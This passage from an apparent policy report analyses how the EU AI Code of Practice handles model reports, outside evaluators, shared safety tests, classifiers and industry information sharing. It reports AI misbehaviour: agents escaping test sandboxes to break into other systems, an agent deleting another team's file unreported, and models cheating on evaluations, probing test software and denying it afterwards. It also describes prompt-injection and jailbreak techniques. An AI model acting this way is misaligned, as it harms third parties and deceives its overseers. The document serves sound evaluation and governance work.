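The large developer decides which of these companies gets the saving. It has some reason to help a modifier, because lower compliance costs make its model more attractive and it could sell the safety information as part of a licence, but it has little reason to help a rival. It can also use its own earlier models as references without asking anyone, so a company with many past models gains more from the appendix than one releasing its first. This is hard to avoid without weakening the test, because a company that doesn't know how a model works shouldn't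 use it as proof that another model is safe. The fairer remedy would be to get the information to companies that have a good use for it. Recital (e) encourages this, but no measure requires it.

Signatories also don't have to repeat parts of a model's earlier assessment that are still appropriate. This clearly helps a developer that updates its own model. It is less clear whether someone who modifies another developer's model can rely on the original assessment in the same way, and they would first need a copy of it.

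### Who sees the Model Report

The Model Report contains most of what a developer knows about a model's systemic risks. It gives the developer's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It includes all test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes the safeguards and their limits, and how the developer expects to develop the model over the next six months.

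| Reader | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| AI Office | The whole report, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove |
| Public | At most a summary, with sensitive parts removed |
| Integrators and modifiers | No guaranteed copy |

Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office gets access to the developer's full report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version immediately. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead but need not include the test results, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

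Under Measure 10.2, the public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. This summary contains high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this as a significant limit on public scrutiny (CSET, 2025).

Integrators' right to documentation, described earlier for the hiring tool, does not extend to the report, so they learn no more about its contents than the public does unless the developer chooses to tell them. The report would not answer all their questions anyway, because it concerns systemic risks. It might show how easily someone can get around the model's refusals, but probably not whether the model treats Polish CVs fairly. Modifiers that take on a developer's duties have the best case for getting a copy, because they have to assess many of the same risks.

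#### Reasons for keeping it confidential

Measure 10.2 allows developers to remove material from the summary to keep safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. The first reason is a serious concern and the best argument for BSA's opposition to publishing test results. The second covers information that would be useful to competitors, such as training methods and plans for the next model.

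These reasons apply more strongly to some parts of the report, and to some readers, than to others. A score on a hacking benchmark reveals much less than a list of the attacks that worked. The chapter already requires outside evaluators who need access to confidential commercial information to agree to protect it. Developers could give modifiers and some integrators the relevant parts of the report on the same terms, perhaps without the plans for future models.

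Another reply is that confidentiality leaves the AI Office as almost the only body that can check developers' claims. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Giving the Office unredacted reports is of limited use if its staff have no time to repeat the tests in them.

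### What outside evaluators may publish

Some of the information that integrators don't get from the Model Report may reach them through outside evaluators. Signatories must normally appoint qualified outside evaluators to test a model before release. A signatory that searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but finds nobody suitable can go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty.

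After release, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both versions where it exists. Access to the less protected version matters because a test of the public version may only measure how well its filter works. Signatories publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, but they choose the evaluators themselves.

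Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. To be protected, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create significant risks to public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's public procedure for disclosing weaknesses.

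Under that procedure, the signatory cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If an evaluator reports a weakness on Monday 4 January 2027, the evaluator can normally publish on 15 February, leaving aside public holidays. Those six weeks give the developer time to fix the problem before attackers read about it, but integrators use the model during that time without knowing about the weakness.

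A longer delay is possible if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase systemic risk. This exception makes sense when publication would reveal a working recipe for a weapon. But the developer first decides whether the exception applies, and the chapter does not name anyone to settle a disagreement. An evaluator could raise the disagreement with the AI Office, which also receives any available reports from the evaluators who tested the model before release.

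These rules make the exemption in Appendix 2 less attractive to everyone except the developer. If a model counts as similarly safe, its developer can save the cost of outside evaluators, but integrators lose the tests those evaluators might have published. The loss is small if outsiders have thoroughly tested the reference model and the two models really are alike, but larger if the reference is an old model that no outsider tested.

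### Company practice and signatories

When the chapter came out in July 2025, CSET judged that it went far beyond industry practice. Assessments of leading companies had found that almost none defined an acceptable level of risk. In another review, fewer than half of the companies reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, and the reported tests seemed to lack validity. The chapter lets developers choose their own limits on acceptable risk but requires them to write those limits down beforehand, which makes them harder to change when a release date approaches.

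Some companies have since described their practice in the chapter's terms. Daws (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. Such statements help readers compare companies, but they are self-reported.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 don't make models with systemic risk, so that chapter has little practical effect on them for now. Signatories meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on shared tests.

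Meta has not signed the Code, and neither have Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Zhipu, whose open-weight models many companies modify. Developers that have not signed must still comply with the Act, but they have not promised to let outside evaluators publish within 30 business days. The legal-terminology company might therefore get its best free model from a developer that has not recognised the Principle of Cooperation.

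Companies that sign the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to CSET, regulators will presume that a company adhering to the Code complies with the Act. Samwald and colleagues more cautiously note that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission has also begun to publish guidance on individual parts of the chapter. Its October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), covers Commitment 8, which divides duties inside a company. The company must assign responsibility for overseeing the management of systemic risk, managing that risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Among other measures, a company can meet the commitment by keeping the executive who monitors risk separate from research and product development. The report offers a checklist based on the legal text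 and on practice in other safety-critical industries. No comparable guidance has appeared on Appendix 2, where modifiers need it more.

### Enforcement since August 2026

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the AI Office's new enforcement powers, which include demanding documents, testing models, ordering corrections, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a regulation, in force since 10 August, on how the Commission gets access to models, chooses independent experts and protects confidential information during a case.

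Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions included how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. The published accounts do not mention questions about Appendix 2 or about sharing risk information with integrators.

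Attention has since shifted to two incidents from the summer, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office sent the two companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By November the Office was asking how the companies had changed their risk assessments, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. Bloomberg then reported that formal investigations could open in December or January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

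The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code may help the Commission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a chapter promising to assess risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. However, that promise is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to something it exempts.

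A less prominent change may prove more useful to integrators. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report, explains that the AI Office has opened a channel through which they can report a developer whose technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity seems to fall short of the Act (高, 2026). The software firm behind the hiring tool could complain to the AI Office without having to win an argument with the developer about what is confidential. The Office can compare the documentation that the firm received with the fuller files and Model Report that only the authorities may see.

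## Shared tests, safety classifiers and templates, and what they save

The Code's Principle of Cooperation assumes that companies save time and money by sharing their test methods. Whether they do depends on how many companies need the test, how much it costs to build, how much work each company has to do to adapt it to its own product, and how hard it is for them to agree.

### The arithmetic of sharing

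Suppose n companies need a test for hidden instructions like the ones that made the furniture retailer's agent leak addresses. If each builds its own at cost F, together they spend nF. If they share, they pay F once. Each company then spends a on adapting the test to its product, and the group spends C on coordination, such as meetings, lawyers and deciding what counts as a failure. Sharing is cheaper when

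nF > F + na + C, which is the same as (n − 1)F > na + C.

For example, if F = €500,000, a = €50,000 and C = €1 million, ten companies working separately spend 10 × €500,000 = €5 million. Working together, they spend €2 million, with €500,000 going to the test, 10 × €50,000 = €500,000 to adapting it and €1 million to coordination.

Three companies would do better to build their own tests, since sharing would cost €1.65 million and separate tests €1.5 million. With four companies, sharing is cheaper. The adaptation cost per company, a, matters as much as the number of companies. With ten companies, sharing saves nothing once a reaches €350,000, because each company is then redoing 70% of the work.

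The formula leaves out the cost of running the test. Ten developers with ten different models each have to pay for computing time and for staff to read the results, whoever wrote the test. Ten integrators that use the same model could save on this too, because they could all use one published result for the model, though they would still have to test their own products.

### What companies report spending

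Arcadia Impact maintains Inspect Evals, a public library of more than 90 AI tests. In a September 2025 appeal for donations, it said it needed about £90,000 to look after the library for three months, enough for roughly three full-time staff. That is about £1,000 per test per quarter, mostly for upkeep, since the tests generally started as other people's research code. If ten organisations each kept their own copy in the same condition, they would spend about £900,000 a quarter in total.

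Running tests can be fairly cheap. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. Finding new attacks costs more. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has paid over $1 million in prizes in public contests to break models' safeguards, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The company has held 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, so the prizes come to about 12 cents per conversation, before staff and computing costs.

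Companies complain about the burden of compliance more readily than they publish figures for it. A position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected that the draft Code's six-monthly reports would divert safety engineers and researchers to "redundant documentation", but did not estimate how many hours or euros this would take. The Code's final text kept the six-monthly updates, but a developer can skip one if nothing relevant has changed since the last, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

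The same paper opposed making developers commit a fixed percentage of engineering hours to safety, because this would give them less reason to invent better techniques and automate the work. The objection seems fair, since a rule that counted hours would favour a developer that wrote a bad test from scratch over one that saved time by borrowing a good test.

### Inspect: free software for running tests

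Besides writing the questions, people who build a test have to send them to the model, give an agent its tools without giving it access to real systems, mark the answers and keep a record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote software called Inspect for these other tasks and released it in May 2024. British taxpayers paid for the original work, and anyone may use, change or sell the software under its MIT licence.

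A test in UK AISI's *Inspect* has three main parts:

- The *dataset* is a table of inputs, each with the right answer or instructions for marking. For the retailer, it might contain 300 customer emails, 100 of them with hidden instructions.
- The *solver* is whatever deals with the input. It can be a bare model or a complete agent with tools, including one built in other software.
- The *scorer* marks the result. Here it would check whether the agent had sent anyone else's address. If the answers are too varied for a simple check, another model can mark them.

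The retailer can repeat the test on a different model by changing the model's name in one command. Inspect works with the main developers' APIs and with downloaded models, so the retailer could compare its supplier's model with an open-weight one before renewing the contract. It would then have its own figure for how often the agent obeys hidden instructions, even if the supplier refused to share one.

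UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (June 2026) gives some evidence of the savings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months. It said Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, which also tests advanced models, built its cloud testing platform on Inspect. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to the core software, and Inspect Evals had grown to over 200 ready-made tests.

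The playbook covers what testers still need when the software is free: somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to control spending on API calls, and enough computing power to host large models. According to AISI, teams rarely document how they set this up, and every team that attempts serious testing does it from scratch. The playbook describes AISI's own arrangements and links to the code where it is public. AISI has since added free tools that cut the cost of each test. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists optstop, which ends a test early when the estimate is precise enough, and Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did.

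The *Inspect* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists start-ups, academics, developers and governments as users, mostly organisations with programmers. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), released in May, still describes the software as a beta version for developers and researchers. A hospital that wanted to test its skin cancer tool would probably have to hire someone to adapt Inspect, which could cost it much more than it would cost a software firm.

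### AILuminate: the same exam for everyone

With Inspect, each company can choose its own test, including an easy one. A common benchmark such as AILuminate prevents that. It comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that also runs the best-known speed tests for AI hardware. The consortium's members pay for most of the work. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe the first full version as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark of the risk and reliability of AI products.

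The MLCommons benchmark tests a system with prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Several specially trained models then evaluate the answers. The system gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons publishes grades for systems in English and French, and has been developing Chinese and Hindi versions.

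A newer benchmark tests how well systems resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It compares a system's ordinary safety grade with its grade under attack. MLCommons tested 39 systems with the draft version, 0.5. For ordinary safety, three got Very Good and none got Excellent. Under attack, none did better than Good, and 35 of the 39 did worse than they had in the ordinary test.

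MLCommons removed the models' names from these results, so a hospital choosing a model can't tell which four held up. The draft covers only single messages in English, although many attacks take a whole conversation. MLCommons also warns that the judging models make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. It planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026 and update it regularly after that. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* mentions further work on agents and on images, which could contain hidden instructions.

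Leaving out the names may have helped a new method gain acceptance while it was still unreliable. It also lets the developers learn from the exercise before their customers do.

### Open safety classifiers

A company that finds a weakness through a test can reduce it with a safety classifier. Meta, which trains large models, released a classifier called Llama Guard in December 2023 and has published several newer versions. It is a language model that takes a user's message or another model's answer, along with a list of forbidden categories, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, it also names the category. Meta paid for the training, and others can download the classifier free, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission.

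The categories work less well for a company with unusual needs. Meta trained newer versions of the classifier on MLCommons' list of hazards. The list includes privacy, so the classifier might flag a reply that gives a sofa buyer's address to a stranger, but the list omits the retailer's own rules, such as a limit on refunds. The retailer could write its own category, but the classifier was trained on few examples of it.

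OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead lets the company that uses it write a policy in ordinary language, such as "the agent may give an address only to the customer who lives there". The classifier then reasons about whether a given text breaks the policy. The retailer can change the policy without retraining the classifier. The classifier comes in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. OpenAI acknowledged that it is slower and more expensive to run than a conventional classifier, and that it can be less accurate than one trained on tens of thousands of good examples.

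OpenAI developed it with help from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that technology companies and foundations set up in February 2025. ROOST makes free safety software for online services and runs a community where companies compare how they use open classifiers. A small firm can borrow a policy there as well as the model that applies it, which is useful because even the best classifier works poorly with a badly written policy.

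#### An independent test

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten open classifiers from Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI on 1,445 prompts from 21 categories of attack. Some prompts came from public benchmarks, and others were new.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, judging 85.3% of the prompts correctly, but it got 91.0% of the public prompts right and only 33.8% of the new ones. These percentages imply that only about a tenth of the prompts, or some 140, were new. With so few, the score on the new prompts could easily be off by eight percentage points, but that matters little when the gap is 57 points. Young suggests that the classifiers may have seen the public prompts in training.

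IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost 6.5 points on the new prompts, the smallest drop of the ten. But some prompts led it and a classifier from Nvidia to write harmful material instead of flagging the request.

An integrator that adopts a free classifier still needs to test it on attacks that its makers have not seen. The retailer might collect a few hundred real complaints, add instructions it has written itself, and use Inspect to run several classifiers on them. It should also count the harmless complaints that each classifier blocks, because a filter that stops every email containing the word "refund" is useless for handling complaints.

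### A compliance template in the public domain

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a developer to write a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and when it will stop. The developer could start with METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) rather than pay lawyers and specialists to draft one from scratch. METR put the example in the public domain, so any company may copy it without asking, paying or crediting METR.

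The template is a framework for an imaginary developer. Markings show which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which come from California's frontier AI law, and which METR added as examples or good practice. A lawyer shortening the document can therefore see which sentences the law requires. METR updated the template on 18 November 2025 to add the California material, including a part on the risks of models that developers use only internally.

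Some of the template's text is ready to use, such as the statement that the imaginary developer runs brief tests each time a model's effective training compute doubles. A bracketed note then marks where the real developer should add its reasons for choosing that point. No template can supply those reasons, and a company that leaves them out may not understand its own commitment.

The example thresholds need the most care. In the August 2025 version, METR sets the cyberattack threshold at the level where a model succeeds half the time on problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect its weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, monitor use and filter harmful answers.

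METR also notes that a framework needs at least one threshold above what the developer's models can already do. AISI reported in 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months, so a developer that copies the eight-hour figure today may be setting a threshold its models have already passed.

METR says it does not believe that the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it would recommend something else if the law did not exist. The template saves drafting time and makes different companies' frameworks easier to compare, but it does not reduce the work of testing a model against the thresholds.

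### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating agents

Most public data on model safety comes from the models' developers. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 as a source that does not rely on what developers disclose. The tracker runs each new model through Gray Swan's own 17 benchmarks and publishes the results under the model's name.

One benchmark, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up storage space that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

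| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences among the top models mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 4% and 63% is far too large to be due to chance. A company that wants an agent to tidy its files can use this comparison without signing a confidentiality agreement or asking anyone's permission.

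The ranking changes with the hazard. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in the tracker's test of hidden instructions. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed against Gemini, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The furniture retailer should give this test more weight than the one for cheating.

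It also changes with the kind of task. In July, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, about cheating in its tests of hacking skill. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi gives figures for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five cheated, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. They looked up solutions on the internet, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for answers. They did not always admit it when asked afterwards. The two Claude models cheated less than the three OpenAI models in AISI's tests, while an OpenAI model did best in Gray Swan's. Both results can be right, since the models and tasks were different.

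#### How independent is it?

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells private tests to developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it grades. Its tracker includes results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently with Gray Swan's own protection added. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models ranked first to fourth for not cheating.

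None of this shows that the results are wrong. Anyone may reuse the data, which Gray Swan publishes for each model and setting, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests exactly because Gray Swan keeps the tasks secret. The best check would be for a second organisation with different customers to run tests using its own scenarios.

Kolter thinks the tracker is useful for companies that download a model and run it for their own staff, since they have to rely on the good behaviour the developer trained into it. These companies often have no contract with the developer (Airbnb and DoorDash had none), so a public score may be the only comparison they get. But the score applies only to the original model with Gray Swan's instructions and tools.

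### Who pays when everyone can wait

In the example with ten companies, each pays €150,000 if they split the cost of the test and its coordination equally. Each also pays €50,000 for adaptation, for a total of €200,000, which is €300,000 less than the €500,000 cost of a private test. A company that contributes nothing and uses the published test pays only the €50,000. If all ten wait for somebody else, nobody builds the shared test. No company would build it alone for the whole group, because that would cost it €1.55 million, much more than a private test.

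Not all ten companies have to join, however. If four split the bill, each pays €375,000 plus €50,000 for adaptation, which is still €75,000 less than working alone. The four may be unhappy that their six rivals benefit without sharing the bill, but they still save money.

The users of Inspect Evals in 2025 included AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND. AISI paid for its maintenance from September to November under a £53,000 contract. Arcadia Impact had asked for enough money to employ three people full time and got enough for 1.2. It expected to have fewer than 45 of the 68 engineering hours it needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes on time.

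Arcadia Impact raised the $50,000 it asked for on a donation website. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a grantmaking fund, and the researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn thought the work deserved hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. The organisations that used the tests had budgets far larger than these sums, but there was no arrangement for charging them.

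Governments can solve the problem by paying for the tools, as Britain did for Inspect. Developers can also pool money. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, partly to support independent, standardised tests. Sometimes a company has already built the tool for itself. Meta needs safety classifiers for its own products, so publishing one costs it little and makes its other models more attractive to integrators. Free-riding does no harm in this case, but Meta decides what to build and when to stop.

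### Depending on the supplier

If a supplier loses interest, an open licence lets users keep and change their copies, but someone still has to maintain them. Arcadia Impact's users reported tests that crashed, and others that kept running with badly configured tools or didn't detect that a model had cheated. Some tests stopped working completely when a widely used Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0.

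Users did not fully trust the tests, so they rechecked them. Each check is sensible, but when ten organisations make the same check, they pay for the same work ten times, which raises *a* in the formula. Paying one maintainer properly would often be cheaper, and the maintainer could also publish the checks so that users would know what was left to do.

If a company's models score best on a test the company developed itself, rivals and customers have reason to wonder whether the test is biased. Anthropic built Petri, an open-source tool for testing whether models behave as intended, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people in the industry will see its results as neutral.

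This is a good answer to the worry about bias. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs, which also works on Inspect. But the more tools Meridian Labs maintains, the more the field depends on one small non-profit and its funders.

### Tests that leak

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in developers' training data. A model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Young's comparison suggests that this happens to classifiers too. Answers can also leak during the test, as when some models in AISI's study searched the internet for solutions.

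Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, and MLCommons doesn't publish its attack prompts, mainly to prevent misuse. But secrecy makes a shared test less useful to integrators, who can't run it on their finished products or check whether the questions suit their customers. They have to trust the organisation that holds the questions.

A mixture of public and private questions seems best. Companies could practise on the public set, while an independent tester keeps the private set and replaces it regularly. A large gap between the scores on the two sets would suggest a leak. Replacing questions costs money every year, so a budget should treat F as a recurring cost.

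Testers can also share what they learn about how agents cheat without sharing the test questions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, encourages evaluators to search the records of test runs for cheating and tell others what they find. If one tester discovers that agents look for the answer file in a particular folder, other testers can move their own answer files.

### When every company has the same filter

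Suppose ten companies each use a filter that misses a particular kind of attack with probability 5%. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, whether the filters are ten different ones that fail independently or ten copies of one. The pattern of failures is very different:

| | Ten independent filters | Ten identical filters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No company fails | 59.9% | 95% |
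| At least one fails | 40.1% | 5% |
| All ten fail | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Identical filters are worse than different ones if the damage grows faster than the number of failures. If one bank is attacked, its customers can use another while it recovers, but not if every bank is down at once. An attacker also gains more from breaking a shared filter, and if the filter is open, can practise on a downloaded copy for weeks unnoticed.

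But the identical filters are safer in this example if one failure is enough. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent needs only one product that will give them. The chance that at least one filter lets the request through is 40% with ten independent filters and 5% with identical ones. For the most dangerous requests, the main aim should be to ensure that no company uses a poor filter, and a good free one helps with that.

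Sharing can also improve the filter. The ten companies in the earlier example could spend some of their €3 million saving on attacking their shared filter and repairing it. If this reduced the chance of a miss from 5% to 2%, the expected number of failures would fall to 0.2, and all ten would fail together less often. When somebody finds a weakness, one repair can protect all ten companies, provided they install it.

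Filters built separately are unlikely to be fully independent. Their makers often use the same public data and similar base models, and may work from the same list of hazards. Llama Guard and AILuminate both follow MLCommons' list, so a company that filters with Llama Guard and tests with AILuminate could miss the same hazard twice and take a good grade as proof that the filter works.

A company can get some of the benefits of variety by using two different filters in sequence. If two independent filters each miss 5% of attacks, together they would miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, while a second copy of the same filter would add nothing. The retailer might use a shared classifier for known attacks and a simple rule of its own that stops the agent from sending more than one customer's address. The rule needs no AI, and an attacker who has studied the classifier at home would not know the rule exists.

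## Sharing among rival developers: the Frontier Model Forum and a planned standards body

A shared classifier is most useful against attacks that its makers already know about, and the first company to see a new attack may be one of their competitors. Suppose one developer finds that hidden instructions get past its model more often if the attacker writes them as a delivery receipt. The trick may well work on rival models too, because developers train them on much of the same public text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. If the developer fixes its own model and tells nobody, the trick may still work on the furniture retailer's agent, which runs on another company's model.

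### What rivals gain by sharing, and what stops them

A hypothetical example shows why rival developers might share the flaws they find. Six developers each find ten serious flaws a year in their own models, no two find the same one, and half of each developer's discoveries also apply to any given rival's model. Working alone, each developer learns of ten flaws in its model. If all six share, each also learns of 5 × 10 × ½ = 25 flaws that it had missed.

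But a developer that tells the others nothing still hears of 25, while each of the other five hears of only 20. The same temptation exists with shared tests, but it is easier to deal with here because everyone in a group of six can see who never contributes. That is a reason to keep such a group small and closed, though doing so leaves out companies that may need the warnings more.

Developers also have reasons not to tell rivals about a flaw. As with telling customers, doing so could expose trade secrets or help attackers. A written warning can also become evidence. If a developer circulates a memo about the receipt trick in March and the retailer's agent leaks addresses in June, the customers' lawyers will ask why the developer had not fixed it. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body through which leading American developers exchange warnings. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident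 Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position.

#### Competition law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Telling a rival about the receipt trick would hardly restrict competition, but agreeing on release dates might. Many useful conversations fall between these two cases. For example, a developer that says it will hold back a model until it has fixed a flaw also reveals its commercial plans. In June, the Forum's director asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

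Three months later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would leave subscribers with less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Much of the alleged coordination happened in public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

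The suit is about the pace of development, not about sharing information on flaws, and a few statements of support may not amount to an agreement. Still, it gives company lawyers a reason to be stricter about what engineers tell their counterparts at other companies. Amodei had anticipated the problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated such talks "or at least" enabled them. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Developers may not need an exemption to share information on flaws. Official guidance listing what they may exchange, such as attacks, weaknesses and test methods, would cover most of this sharing without protecting talks about prices or release dates.

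### The Frontier Model Forum and its agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and it still had these six members in June 2026. Its founders asked it to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what they could share, and all the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025.

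The agreement covers three kinds of information:

| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data, other ways around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate a model, and the methods they use |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously |

Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. For example, a developer could train its model to resist the receipt trick, but presumably could not tell a rival's customers about the trick to win their business. This limit should make members more willing to share, and it makes the exchange easier to defend under competition law.

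The Forum kept the scope narrow so that the teams working on the most serious risks would get information they could use. The receipt trick probably qualifies as a flaw, although the Forum puts most emphasis on weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A vision model's errors on darker skin and a language model's trouble with Polish CVs would not qualify, so the hospital and the hiring firm can't expect the agreement to improve what their suppliers know about these problems.

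#### What members have done with it

Even before the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. After the first year, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used this material to prepare test data and guidance on dual-use prompts, meaning questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

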